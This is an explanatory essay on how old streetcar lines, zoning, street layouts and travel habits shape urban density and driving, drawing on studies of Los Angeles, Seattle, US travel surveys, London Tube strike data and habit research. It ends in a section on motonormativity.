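Brooks and Lutz (2019), in *Vestiges of Transit*, found that the old streetcar routes are still plainly visible in the county's population density. They calculated the distance from each of about 2.3 million properties to the nearest extinct streetcar route and gave each property the population density of its neighborhood. They then sorted the properties by distance and averaged them in groups of 400. They repeated this for every decade from 1940, the first year with suitable data, to 2010.

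Places in Los Angeles less than half a kilometer from a vanished streetcar line are more than twice as dense as places two kilometers away, according to *Long Dead Streetcars Still Shape L.A. Neighborhoods*, a Zócalo Public Square article in which Brooks and Lutz explain the work. The denser places have more homes, with about the same number of people in each. At 0.3 kilometers from the lines, density rose from a little over 3,000 people per square kilometer in 1940 to just under 6,000 in 2010. At 2.7 kilometers, it was about 3,000 lower in both years.

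The density gap has not closed in 70 years, although there were no streetcars for most of the last 50. It has shrunk considerably in proportional terms, though. Judging from the figures, the distant places had only a few hundred people per square kilometer in 1940 and about 3,000 in 2010. The areas built around the car filled up, while the streetcar areas added about as many people per square kilometer.

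Brooks and Lutz tested several explanations for the pattern.

The lines might have run through places that were attractive for other reasons, but adjusting for features such as distance to major roads and to modern transit stations shrank the gap by only about a third. The order of events in Minneapolis also fits a streetcar effect. *Hysteresis & urban rail* (Block-Schachter and Zhao, 2015) cites a study there in which streetcars came before density within 800 meters of the lines, although it also cites a study of New York in which commercial density came before the subways.

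Surviving old buildings account for part of the density where streetcar tracks had been. But Brooks and Lutz found that developers also built more densely there after 1963, when there were no streetcar customers.

Zoning closely matches the pattern of density around the old lines. Near them, the rules allow about 25 percent more homes on residential land, and properties are 40 percent more likely to be in a non-residential zone. When Brooks and Lutz compared only properties with the same zoning, those near the lines were no denser than those farther away. The city's first zoning map, from 1922, allowed more construction near the lines, where builders had already built more densely. About 30 percent of properties have since been rezoned, two thirds of them to a lower density, but rezoning was no more common near the lines than far from them, so the pattern remained.

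The remaining explanation is agglomeration, the self-reinforcing benefit of being near other people and firms. Shops draw customers for the shops next door, and a street with many residents can support a café that attracts more residents. Brooks and Lutz never found a satisfactory way to measure this effect in Los Angeles. In the 2021 article, Brooks and Denoeux say it may have worked alongside zoning but doubt that it is the full explanation, because the benefits of clustering were so different in the 1890s. The 2019 paper concludes that regulation and clustering reinforced each other.

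The zoning result does not prove that zoning caused the density. If planners had drawn the map to match the buildings, without influencing what was built, two properties with the same zoning would still tend to have the same kind of building, and the density gap would disappear from the comparison just as it did here. Brooks and Lutz say in Zócalo Public Square that they cannot tell whether zoning causes the density or whether the politics and economics behind it do.

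### Why the map outlasts the buildings

Seattle's records make it easier to separate the effect of zoning from that of existing buildings. Twinam (2018), in *The long-run impact of zoning*, studied parcels in 13 central neighborhoods, using the city's first zoning map from 1923, land-use surveys from 1920 and 1952, and the complete rezoning of 1957. The 1923 map was about twice as important as actual land use in predicting the 1957 map, though location and transportation mattered more than either. A parcel zoned for business or commerce in 1923 was as much as 31 percentage points more likely to get similar zoning in 1957 than one zoned for apartments, even after Twinam controlled for three decades of land-use change.

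In 1953, 153 of the parcels had a use that the zoning did not allow. The 1957 revision allowed the existing use on only 39 percent of them.

Twinam suggests that zoning maps last for three reasons. Planners start a revision from the previous map, they want to give investors some stability, and property values come to reflect the rules, which creates "a natural constituency" for keeping them. The last reason matters most in a suburb. A family that pays extra for a house on a quiet street is paying partly for the zoning. If most of its savings are in the house, a proposal for apartments at the corner looks like a threat to those savings.

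Among about 50,000 single-family homes sold in Chicago between 2000 and 2012, prices were 1.2 to 1.6 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in the amount of surrounding land that was zoned for single-family homes in 1923. Land zoned for commerce lowered the price of a house when it was within a quarter mile and raised it when it was half a mile to a mile away. Buyers want shops nearby but not next door, and homeowners who vote with the sale price in mind will want the same. If every neighborhood pushes shops a little farther away, residents can't walk to them.

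Local voters control zoning through the city council and public hearings. Most of the people who would move into new apartments live elsewhere and can't vote there. Brooks and Denoeux call adding density to existing neighborhoods "politically excruciating" and think it is easiest in former industrial areas, where few neighbors are around to object.

Money can't fully explain the resistance, though. Tanrisever's *Upzoning and Neighborhood Change* found that when Los Angeles relaxed its zoning, the number of homes increased and house prices rose. An owner who gains the right to put four homes on a lot has something more valuable to sell. A self-interested owner would do best with a looser rule on their own lot and a strict one on everybody else's, but zoning maps rarely allow that. Many homeowners are also defending the quiet, the parking or the school, and some object to the kind of people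 they expect to move in.

### Rules written for the car

Los Angeles drew its 1922 zoning map around a streetcar system that was already losing riders, and the pattern is still there a century later. The rules for car suburbs were written while car use was growing. It is reasonable to expect that they would also preserve the suburban pattern if people had less need to drive for whatever reason, such as better transit or expensive fuel. This is an inference from the streetcar, since no large American region has yet given up the car.

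The car's pattern may be even harder to change than the streetcar's. Zoning mostly sets maximums, so an owner may nearly always build less than the limit. The streetcar districts kept their density because the rules permitted it and because it seldom pays to tear down a large building to put up a small one. In a car suburb, the rules forbid denser building, so an owner who wants to replace one house with six homes, or a parking lot with shops, needs the city to change the law first. The two common minimums in zoning, for lot size and parking, also push toward lower density.

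These rules only partly explain low density. Houston, the only major American city without comprehensive zoning, is also spread out and full of cars. Its other legal controls on land use make it an imperfect test, but its example suggests that cheap land and fast roads would have produced considerable sprawl under almost any rules. Los Angeles also shows that a car-oriented district can grow denser within its rules, at least until its empty lots run out.

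Rail's return to Los Angeles is the closest thing to a test of whether new transport can remake a place built for the car. *Does Zoning Help or Hinder Transit-Oriented (Re)Development?* (Schuetz, Giuliano and Shin, 2016) notes that the region added its stations, from 1990 on, to areas that were already built up and had auto-oriented zoning. A companion paper, *Is Los Angeles Becoming Transit Oriented?* (Giuliano, Schuetz and Shin, 2016), found no evidence of a change in employment density or new housing near stations within five years of their opening. Between five and ten years after opening, only some of the stations had gained jobs nearby.

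## How much the layout of a place changes driving

Americans in sparsely settled places drive more than those in dense ones. Duranton and Turner (2018), in *Urban form and driving*, ranked the population of the continental United States by the number of residents and jobs in the square kilometer around each home. The 10 percent in the sparsest places drove about 12,000 miles per person a year, while the 10 percent in the densest drove about 7,800, or 35 percent less. The densest places were about 870 times as dense as the sparsest.

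That gap does not prove that density reduces driving. City and rural residents also differ in age, income and family size, and some city residents moved there because they dislike driving. The more these differences explain the gap, the less people would change their driving if their suburb were built differently.

### Measuring the layout

Planning researchers sort the features of a place into five groups, each with a name that starts with D:

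- Density is the number of residents, homes or jobs per unit of land.
- Diversity is the mix of land uses. A common score is lowest where one use covers all the land and highest where homes, shops and offices have equal shares.
- Design mostly means the street network, such as the number of intersections per square mile or the share of them where four streets meet.
- Destination accessibility is how much people can reach from home. Researchers count the jobs within a given travel time or measure the distance to downtown, usually the main job center.
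- Distance to transit is the shortest route along the streets from a home to the nearest stop, as Nelson (2017), in *Compact Development Reduces VMT*, explains.

Researchers usually report the effect of each measure as an elasticity. An elasticity of −0.04 for density means that a place with 1 percent more density has 0.04 percent less driving per person. For bigger changes the percentages compound:

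$$\frac{\text{new driving}}{\text{old driving}} = \left(\frac{\text{new density}}{\text{old density}}\right)^{\text{elasticity}}$$

Respected researchers have published estimates of the elasticity of driving with respect to density as far apart as −0.04 and −0.22. Doubling density would cut driving by about 3 percent at the first value and about 14 percent at the second.

### What two reviews found

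*Travel and the Built Environment* (Ewing and Cervero, 2010) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covering the research that existed at the end of 2009. According to *Combined Effects of Compact Development*, which draws on its results, only 60 of more than 200 studies had usable measures. Ewing and Cervero averaged the elasticities, giving more weight to studies with larger samples.

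In 2017 Mark Stevens, a planning professor at the University of British Columbia, published an analysis of 37 studies from 1996 to 2015. He used meta-regression, which estimates how a study's methods affect its result, to adjust for two suspected biases. People may choose neighborhoods that suit the way they like to travel, and researchers may report mainly statistically significant results. Ewing and Cervero (2017), in *“Does Compact Development Make People Drive Less?” The Answer Is Yes*, compare his results with their own. A selection follows. In the two distance rows, a minus sign means that people who live closer drive less.

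| Measure | Ewing and Cervero's 2010 average | Weighted average of Stevens's studies | Stevens's result after both adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population density | −0.04 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Job density | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Land-use mix | −0.09 | −0.07 | +0.11 |
| Intersection or street density | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.14 |
| Jobs within reach by car | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Distance to downtown | −0.22 | +0.01 | −0.63 |
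| Distance to nearest transit stop | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

The estimates for streets, jobs within reach and transit hardly change between columns, which is a good reason to believe them. The downtown estimate goes from zero to −0.63 depending on how Stevens treated the same studies, so neither figure deserves much trust. Part of the problem is that the sample mixes very different cities. Driving rises with distance from downtown in Copenhagen but falls in Mexico City, because many low-income workers there live in cheap housing on the outskirts and rely on public transport. Ewing and Cervero point out that driving rises with distance in 9 of the 11 studies.

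For population density, most of the change from −0.04 to −0.22 comes from the newer set of studies, whose weighted average is already −0.15. Adjusting for people's choice of neighborhood accounts for the rest. Most researchers expected this adjustment to shrink the estimated effect of density, because they thought neighborhood choice exaggerated it. But only 10 of the 37 studies control for that choice, so the adjustment compares them with 27 studies that used different methods in different places. Ewing and Cervero, who call themselves "advocates of compact development", wrote that they may like the result but question the method.

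Stevens concluded that compact development features "do not appear to have much influence on driving". Ewing and Cervero questioned his standard of comparison, because a review had put the long-run elasticity of driving with respect to fuel prices at −0.29, not much larger than his −0.22 for density. But they overstated the effect of living closer to downtown. They wrote that halving the distance would cut driving by 22 percent on their estimate and 63 percent on his, but with compounding the cuts are 14 and 35 percent.

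Their better argument is that a compact neighborhood differs from a sprawling one in many ways at once. If a neighborhood doubled its density, land-use mix score, intersection density and number of jobs within reach by car, and halved its distance to transit, the 2010 average elasticities, which add up to −0.50, imply that driving would fall by about 29 percent. This is probably too high, because the averages come from studies that controlled for different things and some of the measures overlap. Few existing suburbs could change that much.

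### A closer look at density

Duranton and Turner avoided the problem of combining unlike studies by analyzing one large survey from 2008 and 2009, with 99,875 households in metropolitan areas. They measured density by counting the residents and jobs within ten kilometers of each home. The elasticity of driving with respect to density was between −0.07 and −0.10 in most of their estimates, and it barely changed when they left out New York.

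| Elasticity of driving to density | Cut in driving if density doubles | Increase in density needed for a 20 percent cut | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 3 percent | about 265-fold | Ewing and Cervero's 2010 average, with other features of the place held constant in many of the studies |
| −0.07 | 5 percent | about 25-fold | Low end of Duranton and Turner's range |
| −0.22 | 14 percent | not quite threefold | Stevens's meta-regression of 37 studies |

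The middle value has the best support for the United States, because it comes from consistent data on a large sample and holds up under many changes of method. It implies that raising density does little to reduce driving. Duranton and Turner note that metropolitan Portland, Oregon, known for policies that favor compact growth, raised the average density of its neighborhoods by only 9 percent between 2000 and 2010. By their estimates, that would cut driving by less than 1 percent. Moving people into dense areas also lowers density in the places they leave, where the remaining residents then drive more.

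Duranton and Turner disagree with the planning researchers about why density matters. Ewing and Cervero regard density mainly as a stand-in for other features, and think that people in dense housing without nearby shops, jobs and connected streets will still drive. Their example is Portland's suburbs, which are fairly dense but depend on cars outside the light-rail corridors. Duranton and Turner found that after they accounted for the number of jobs and residents within ten kilometers, other features, such as the ratio of jobs to residents, had no measurable effect. Even halving the distance to downtown cut driving by only about 1 percent. They suspect that other researchers measured density poorly and so attributed its effect to other features.

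These positions are closer than they seem. The number of people who live or work within ten kilometers roughly indicates how many shops, offices and friends are within a short drive, which is close to what planners call destination accessibility. An apartment block in a distant field raises the density there but gives residents hardly anything new to reach.

The survey also shows that when density doubles, the average trip gets about 10 percent shorter, while the number of trips rises by about 1 percent. Traffic is slower in denser places, so people spend almost as much time traveling, which fits Metz's observation that people almost everywhere travel for about an hour a day on average. The households made 89 percent of their trips in private vehicles, and even among the densest 1 percent, transit carried only 6.4 percent of trips. Within the range of densities found in most of the United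 States, greater density mainly shortens car trips, which cuts fuel use without making people much less dependent on cars.

### Do people who dislike driving choose walkable places?

The main objection to all these estimates is residential self-selection. Someone who hates driving may rent an apartment near a train station, and someone who enjoys it may buy a house at the end of a cul-de-sac. A survey would then find less driving near the station even if the station did not change how much anyone drove.

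The bias could also go the other way. Duranton and Turner point out that people who love restaurants and movies have a good reason to live near many of them. These people would make many trips wherever they lived, so their presence would make density seem to reduce driving less than it does.

The simplest test compares similar people by adjusting for income, age, household size and, in some newer studies, attitudes to travel. In Duranton and Turner's survey, the elasticity was −0.087 with no adjustments and −0.082 with many, which suggests the households' visible traits explain little of the effect. Adjusting for attitudes addresses the objection more directly but can overcorrect. A person who has lived in a suburb for ten years may like driving partly because of the suburb, so adjusting for that preference removes some of the effect researchers want to measure.

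Duranton and Turner also used neighborhoods whose density had changed. In a neighborhood that grew denser between 1990 and 2010, many residents had moved in when it was sparse. If density itself reduces driving, those residents should now drive less. If dense places only attract people who drive little, driving should lag until enough newcomers arrive, so it should be more closely related to the 1990 density than to the change since. The elasticity of driving was −0.075 with respect to the 1990 density and −0.063 with respect to the change, so this sorting would account for about one sixth of the total effect. The second figure is imprecise, however, and the data are consistent with no sorting or with considerably more than a sixth.

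Another problem is that some places may encourage both building and driving, such as a town with a beautiful coast. To deal with this, Duranton and Turner predicted density from aquifers, earthquake risk and landslide risk, which affect where people build but should have little direct effect on how far they drive. The results were similar, from −0.07 to −0.13. This method doesn't solve self-selection, because people still choose whether to live in the dense places that geology helped to create.

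### Following people who move

A more direct test is to compare the same household in two places. In *The Role of People vs. Places in Individual Carbon Emissions*, Lyubich (2023) linked two decades of U.S. census records to follow more than 250,000 people who moved. She estimated each household's carbon emissions from home energy and commuting before and after the move, and compared the change with the average difference in emissions between the old place and the new one.

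When households moved, their emissions changed by about 60 percent of the gap in average emissions between neighborhoods and about 90 percent of the gap between cities. The shares were the same for moves to cleaner and to dirtier places. For example, a household that moves from a neighborhood averaging 20 tons per household to one averaging 15 would cut its emissions by about 3 tons. If people's own traits explained the whole gap, its emissions would stay the same, and if the place explained the whole gap, they would fall by 5 tons. People do sort themselves among neighborhoods, but the place accounts for more than half of the average difference.

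This design assumes that people don't change in unobserved ways when they move. A couple that has a baby and buys a house in the suburbs would emit more even if the suburb had no effect. Lyubich adjusts for children and income, but cannot adjust for changes in preferences, such as a new wish for a garden. Her records of movers are about ten years apart on average, so habits that persist for a few months after a move should have little effect on her results.

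Place can explain most of the gap between neighborhoods but only a small part of the differences between all households, because next-door neighbors differ a great deal. In the published version of *The Role of People versus Places in Individual Carbon Emissions*, Lyubich (2025) found that places account for 14 to 23 percent of the overall variation in emissions. Still, moving from a neighborhood with a place effect one standard deviation above the mean to one with an effect one standard deviation below it would cut a household's emissions by about 40 percent.

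Lyubich's results are weaker evidence about driving than they first appear, because about 80 percent of the emissions she measured come from heating, cooling and powering homes, and the rest from commuting. She left out trips to school and the supermarket because the census doesn't ask about them. A neighborhood can have a low place effect because it has mild winters, clean electricity or small apartments. In the working paper, the share of variation attributed to neighborhoods fell from about 25 to about 15 percent when she removed the influence of climate, energy prices and the carbon in the electricity supply. She also measured the combined effect of a place's features, so her work can't show which of them a planner should change.

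### When walkable homes are scarce

Correcting for self-selection, which usually lowers the estimated effect of compact development, would underestimate that effect if there were too few walkable homes for the people who want them. In that case, some people who would like to walk to the shops live in car suburbs because that was what they could find or afford, and they drive as much as their neighbors. A new walkable neighborhood would attract these people in particular, and they would drive less once they lived there. Since this change would require both their preference and the new layout, subtracting the part that depends on preference would leave out reductions in driving that the neighborhood made possible.

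The argument holds only while demand for walkable homes exceeds supply. Once everyone who wanted one had one, any additional walkable homes would go to people who preferred to drive and might keep doing so.

Smart Growth America, which campaigns for compact development, argues in *Driving Down Emissions* (2020) that demand for it exceeds supply by "a very large amount". The claim is plausible, because zoning that forbids apartments and shops across most of a suburb would produce such a shortage. But it comes from an advocate, and people's answers depend on what a survey offers them. Ewing and Cervero cite a survey in the Salt Lake City region in which people wanted shops, transit and jobs within easy reach but did not want to live in or next to dense development. Those wishes conflict, because a shop within walking distance needs enough customers within walking distance. Some of the apparent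 demand would probably disappear if buyers had to accept apartments nearby to get a grocery store.

### A century of streets

Density can change within a few decades if the law allows it, but the street network is much more permanent. *A century of sprawl in the United States* (Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball, 2015) tracks changes in the US street network using the number of roads that meet at each junction. A dead end counts as one, a T-junction as three and a crossroads as four. A perfect grid averages close to 4, while a subdivision with ten dead ends and ten T-junctions averages 2. The paper also records the share of junctions that are dead ends and the share where at least four roads meet.

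The study dated the streets by matching them to tax records that give the year nearby buildings were built. The records cover 226 counties with about a third of the country's urban population. The average for new streets began to fall in the mid-1920s, before most households had cars, and fell faster after 1950. It reached its lowest point, about 2.60, around 1994. By 2012 it had recovered to about 2.83, roughly the level of the 1960s.

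Official advice may have helped to spread the cul-de-sac. It was a prominent feature of Radburn, New Jersey, a planned town, in 1928, and the Federal Housing Administration, whose mortgage standards favored uniform tracts, recommended it in a 1936 report. The later recovery in street connectivity is harder to explain. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball doubt that gasoline prices caused it, since it began before prices rose in the 2000s and the price spike around 1980 had produced no such change. They think a likelier cause is New Urbanism, a design movement that favors connected streets and walkable neighborhoods. The movement held its founding congress in 1993, and several counties with large improvements had local policies against cul-de-sacs. They consider this evidence only suggestive, partly because some cities with similar policies, such as Portland, did not stand out.

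Disconnected streets make people drive more because they lengthen the route between places that are close together. Two houses that back onto each other may be half a mile apart by road if each is on its own cul-de-sac. The detour takes a minute or two by car but ten minutes on foot. A bus also has to wind through the subdivision or stay on the main road, far from most of the houses.

The measured effect on travel is modest. A 2017 study by Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball, summarized in Urbanism Next's *More Connected Urban Roads Decreases US GHG Emissions*, puts the elasticity of vehicle ownership with respect to street connectivity at −0.15. If that applies to the average number of roads per junction, the increase in that average for new streets from 1994 to 2012 would lower car ownership in the new neighborhoods by a little over 1 percent. Raising the average from its 1994 level to 3.47,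 the figure for Stapleton, a New Urbanist development in Denver, would lower car ownership by about 4 percent.

In *The Influence of Neighborhood Design on the Sustainability of US Suburbs*, Salazar-Miranda (2025) found a larger effect. She scored 60,421 urban neighborhoods on four features of the British garden-city style of planning: irregular blocks, a hierarchy of major and minor roads, cul-de-sacs and winding streets. She then compared neighborhoods in the same metropolitan area and at a similar distance from the center. Car travel in the highest-scoring fifth produced 0.185 tonnes more carbon dioxide per person each year than in the rest. At the emission rate she used, that is about 460 miles of driving, or roughly nine miles a week. According to Sustainability Online's *Suburban neighbourhood design plays a major part in driving emissions in US*, the published version attributes 38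 percent of the extra car emissions of suburban living to design and the rest to location.

Her method leaves more room for self-selection than Lyubich's. The comparison adjusts for geography but not for residents' income or family size, and people who like driving may be drawn to quiet cul-de-sacs. She also used the rise and fall of the garden-city fashion to isolate the effect of design, but as with Duranton and Turner's use of geology, people still choose which neighborhood to live in. Her driving figures are federal estimates based on a national travel survey, not readings from residents' cars. The effect is probably real, given the other evidence on streets, but it may be smaller than 460 miles.

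### Why streets outlast buildings

London rebuilt on almost the same streets after the fire of 1666, and so did San Francisco after the earthquake and fire of 1906. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball (2025) write in *A high-resolution global time series of street-network sprawl* that street patterns usually survive wartime bombing too. An owner can replace a house without the neighbors having to do anything, but to move a street, a city has to redraw the boundaries of every lot along it and reroute its traffic. Opening a dead end is harder still, because the new road may need land where a house stands, and residents of a quiet cul-de-sac rarely want through traffic.

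Street patterns also influence what developers build next. Metropolitan areas with disconnected streets in 1991 built the most disconnected new ones over the following two decades. Some of this reflects hills, local politics and other conditions that don't change. But Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball also suspect path dependence, since a developer gains little from building a walkable neighborhood where there is nothing to walk to.

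For the same reason, improvements take a long time to show. New streets grew more connected after 1994, but they remained less connected than the average existing street until about 2012, so the country's network as a whole kept getting less connected. Much of the world has not reached that turning point. Scientific American (2020), reporting on a global study by Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball, described many cities as repeating the rapid American sprawl of the 1970s and 1980s. Bangkok had some of the most disconnected streets of any major city, but Japan's cities kept theirs connected, so growth does not have to produce dead ends.

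### Small savings that last

Nine miles a week is little more than one average American errand by car. But a household saves those miles without having to decide to, and the next household in the house will save them too.

The suburb in the earlier emissions table, with 10,000 residents, emits 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from driving. If connected streets saved 0.185 tonnes per person each year, as Salazar-Miranda estimates, the suburb's annual emissions would fall by 1,850 tonnes, or about 6 percent. Over a century, with the same cars, that would save 185,000 tonnes, about six years of the suburb's emissions. Choosing connected streets at the planning stage could cost little, since the developer has to lay out streets anyway, although a grid may use more land for roads.

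The cars will change, however. If their emissions per mile fell steadily to zero over 30 years, the total savings would be about 28,000 tonnes, less than one year of the suburb's present emissions. The carbon a street plan locks in therefore depends heavily on how quickly the cars change. But after gasoline cars were gone, residents of the disconnected version of the suburb would still drive about 4.6 million more miles every year, which would take time and money and add to traffic.

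## How driving becomes a habit and a norm

A street plan sets the distance from a house to the supermarket, but the people in the house choose how to make the trip. Most of them soon stop considering that choice each time and travel out of habit.

Once driving is a habit, the situation triggers it without much thought, and people's intentions matter less. *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change* (Thomas, Poortinga and Sautkina, 2016) cites a review of 29 studies in which intentions account for about 28 percent of the variation in how people travel, and habit for almost as much. The stronger a driver's car habit, the less likely they are to act on an intention to take the bus.

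The cue can trigger the behavior even when the reward is gone. In one experiment, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate far more stale popcorn in a cinema than people with a weak habit did. In a dark room that was not a cinema, the difference disappeared.

People with strong travel habits look into alternatives less, and other experiments found this even for trips that are new to them. A driver who tried the bus five years ago, when it came every forty minutes, may not know that it now comes every ten. The mistake hurts her a little each day, and nothing prompts her to check. Seto and colleagues add that most people avoid the risk of trying an unfamiliar way to travel, and that habit influences drivers more than it influences transit riders.

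### Habit or no alternative?

Two neighbors drive to the same office every day. One could take a direct bus but has never looked it up. The other works a late shift that ends after the last bus. A travel survey would record the same behavior for both, but better bus information might change what the first one does and wouldn't help the second.

One way to tell them apart is to interrupt the usual trip for a while and then restore the original conditions. Someone who had no workable alternative will return to the old trip on the first day, while someone who had overlooked a good one may stay with it. However, a person who knew about the bus all along and prefers the car will also go back. Not returning is therefore evidence of habit or ignorance, but returning doesn't show whether someone lacked an alternative or preferred the old trip.

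In the interviews reported in *Understanding how and why travel mode changes*, two people changed how they traveled while their car was in the garage. Interviewees changed only when they had a suitable alternative. Those without one kept traveling as before, though some planned to get a driving license or a bicycle. When a bus service got worse, people who drove were unaffected because they weren't using it.

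Nishina studied a 2,000-yen Japanese ticket that covered several forms of transport at no extra charge. Some holders still used only the one they knew, which Nishina calls "modal inertia". Price and access don't easily explain this, although the familiar option may have gone where they wanted to go.

### Two days without the Tube

The best-measured interruption is a strike on the London Underground. The 48-hour strike began on the evening of February 4, 2014, and closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of that time. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) uses four weeks of electronic fare card records, which show where each traveler entered and left the network before, during and after the strike.

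Larcom and colleagues picked out 18,113 commuters who traveled every working morning outside the strike and on at least one strike day. Of these, 6,946 had made exactly the same trip every morning before the strike. The researchers wanted to know how many of this group were making a different trip on February 14, a week after normal service resumed. Some people would have changed anyway, so the researchers compared commuters the strike had disrupted with those it had not.

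| Who counts as disrupted | Extra share who had switched a week later |
|---|---|
| Anyone who made a different trip during the strike | 5.4 percentage points |
| Anyone whose usual first or last station closed | 2.6 percentage points |
| Anyone whose trip took at least 20 percent more or less time | 1.2 percentage points |

Larcom and colleagues prefer the first figure, because the others miss some people who had to change, such as those whose interchange station closed. But the people who changed their trip during the strike include some who change easily and would be more likely to switch later with or without a strike. The second figure largely avoids this problem because commuters had no control over the station closures, even if it is too low. A range of roughly 3 to 5 percent seems reasonable.

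This is a small minority, but these people had made the same trip every morning. They could have gone back to their old route and didn't, so the new one was presumably better, and they had overlooked it the whole time they had been commuting that way.

Larcom and colleagues think the strike's effect came from commuters learning about other routes rather than forming new habits, since two days is too short for that. Many of those affected kept trying different routes for several days afterward before settling on one. London's Tube map shows the order of stations but badly distorts the distances between them. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only 260 meters apart, yet many people pay to ride between them. The strike had a stronger effect on commuters who lived where the map was more distorted.

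Applying this to driving takes some care, because a Tube commuter who changes stations gives up nothing, whereas a driver who switches to the bus leaves an expensive car unused. The follow-up also lasted only a week. The failure to search probably does carry over, since a suburban driver has even less reason than a Tube passenger to find out where the buses go.

Fujii and Garling (2003), in *Development of Script-Based Travel Mode Choice After Forced Change*, surveyed frequent drivers during an eight-day freeway closure and again a year later. Those who had switched to public transit during the closure were still using it more than those who had not. This suggests that a short interruption can have a lasting effect, but the drivers chose whether to switch, and those who did may have lived closer to a good transit line.

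### A month of free bus rides

Researchers can avoid that problem by running an experiment in which they choose who gets the interruption. Fujii and Kitamura (2003), in *What does a one-month free bus ticket do to habitual drivers?*, gave 23 drivers a free bus pass for a month and gave 20 others nothing. They measured attitudes, habits, and how often people drove and took the bus just before the month, just after it, and a month later.

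Seto and colleagues report that drivers who received a free one-month bus pass had a higher opinion of the bus and rode it more often a month after the pass expired. The fare was back to normal by then, so price can't explain the difference. The free month had apparently changed their opinion of the bus or reminded them that it was an option.

The study had only 43 drivers, so a few enthusiasts could account for much of the result, and one month is a short follow-up. Seto and colleagues doubt that the effects of such offers last, especially where the alternative doesn't suit people's preferences. A free ticket also doesn't help drivers who have no useful bus route. In Travelwest's *Impact of a free 1 month public transport ticket on mode choice*, a summary of research for transport planners, the effect of a free ticket depended on whether drivers felt they had a real opportunity to commute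 by transit.

The wider record of attempts to change how people travel is not encouraging. Seto and colleagues cite a review of 77 studies, fewer than a fifth of which had strong methods. Only half of those, about seven, found that car use fell.

### When people move

In psychology, the habit discontinuity hypothesis holds that habits are easier to change after a person moves home or changes jobs. According to Verplanken, Walker and colleagues in *Context change and travel mode choice*, the disruption makes people more likely, for a time, to think about what they do.

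A study of 433 employees of an English university found that, among people with strong environmental concerns, those who had moved within the past year drove less than those who had not. The researchers' explanation is that moving makes people reconsider how they travel, and that people who reconsider act more on their values.

Thomas and colleagues repeated the test on 18,053 British commuters from a national survey. They adjusted for age, sex, income, social class and whether people lived in a rural or urban area.

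| Time in the current home | Estimated chance of commuting alone by car |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 54 percent |
| 12 months | 60 percent |
| 10 years | 64 percent |

Most of the rise came in the first year, as the hypothesis predicts. People with strong environmental views also tended to drive less soon after a move, but this association weakened over time.

The pattern has other possible explanations, because the survey compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone through a move. Someone who arrived last month may not have bought a car yet, or may be renting near a station for now. The adjustments don't cover children, distance to work or the quality of local buses, any of which could differ between newcomers and people who have stayed ten years. Even in the first month, when the window for changing habits should be widest, more than half of commuters were driving alone.

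Two further findings separate habit from the other changes a move brings. When the British office of the conservation charity WWF moved, its staff reported that their commute felt less automatic, including those who kept traveling the same way. This supports the first half of the hypothesis, that a new setting weakens the habit, but it also means that people can reconsider and make the same choice. Ralph and Brown (2019), in *The role of habit and residential location in travel behavior change programs*, found that a program for recent movers still worked after they adjusted for where people lived. They regard this as indirect evidence that information helps when people are already reconsidering.

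Interrupting drivers' routines may have the most effect on those with a reason to change. In one such experiment, described in Travelwest's *The role of habit in travel behaviour*, drivers with both a strong car habit and a strong sense of moral obligation to drive less were more likely to cut back than those with neither.

The hypothesis is probably right about habits but too optimistic about how much moving reduces driving. A move weakens the old cue, but many people work out how they will get to the office before they sign the lease. If they choose a house where they need a car, the chance to break the habit has passed by the time they move in.

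### What people learn young

Americans who reached driving age during the oil crises of the 1970s were still driving less in 2000. Severen and van Benthem's *Formative Experiences and the Price of Gasoline* traces this to changes in the price of gasoline when these drivers were 15 to 18. The price rose from 63 cents to $1.31 a gallon between late 1978 and early 1981. People who were teenagers then drove 3.6 to 8.7 percent less than people born earlier or later, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Price Shocks in Formative Years Scar Consumption for Life*, an article about the research from van Benthem's business school.

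Duranton and Turner's estimates imply that doubling the density around a person's home cuts driving by about 5 percent. A price shock that was over by 1981 reduced this group's driving by about as much two decades later.

People born around 1964 could differ from others for many reasons, so Severen and van Benthem also used price changes in other years and differences between states. They found the same pattern. Recessions and income did not explain it, and neither did the cost of learning to drive, which might have led teenagers to put off getting a license when gasoline was expensive.

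Ordinary habit doesn't explain it well either. A habit grows with repetition, so a price shock at 25, after years of driving, should have a lasting effect too. Severen and van Benthem found no such effect outside the teenage years. They think people form a lasting taste for driving, or a lasting sense of its cost, around the time they learn to drive. Many of these teenagers weren't paying for the gasoline, but van Benthem points out that their families would have talked about the price at dinner.

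Where people have lived before also seems to affect how many cars they own. *Unpacking Preference* (Weinberger and Goetzke, 2010) uses 2000 census data on recent movers to argue that earlier experience shapes car ownership. Research described in Government Technology's *Study* found that people who move from rural areas to a city own more cars than neighbors who grew up there, while people who leave a city for the suburbs own fewer than their new neighbors.

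The effect also appears in adulthood. WSU Metro Center's *Early exposure to public transportation can lead to more sustainable travel* reports that people who lived near good transit in their twenties or thirties were more likely to use transit later and owned fewer cars, even if they moved somewhere with poor service. Self-selection could explain some of this, since people who like transit may choose to live near it. This is less of a concern for childhood exposure because children don't choose where they live, though they may inherit their parents' tastes.

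These findings suggest one way car dependence could pass from parents to children without anyone intending it. A child who grows up in a suburb where every trip is by car reaches adulthood with little idea of how to manage without one, and may choose to live in a similar place. The gasoline study shows only that early experience can lower driving for decades, but it is reasonable to guess that early experience can also raise it.

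### Judging cars by different rules

People can take driving for granted even if they don't drive. *Motonormativity*, by Walker, Tapp and Davis, reports a 2016 survey of 2,157 British adults. A randomly chosen half saw five statements about driving, and the other half saw the same statements with a word or two changed so that they were about something else.

Among those who read that people shouldn't smoke in crowded areas where others have to breathe the fumes, 75 percent agreed, compared with 17 percent of those who read the same statement about driving. Answers also differed on theft from the street, the risk of injury and whether society has to accept the consequences of driving or drinking. They did not differ on whether a delivery driver or a chef may bend safety rules to stay profitable.

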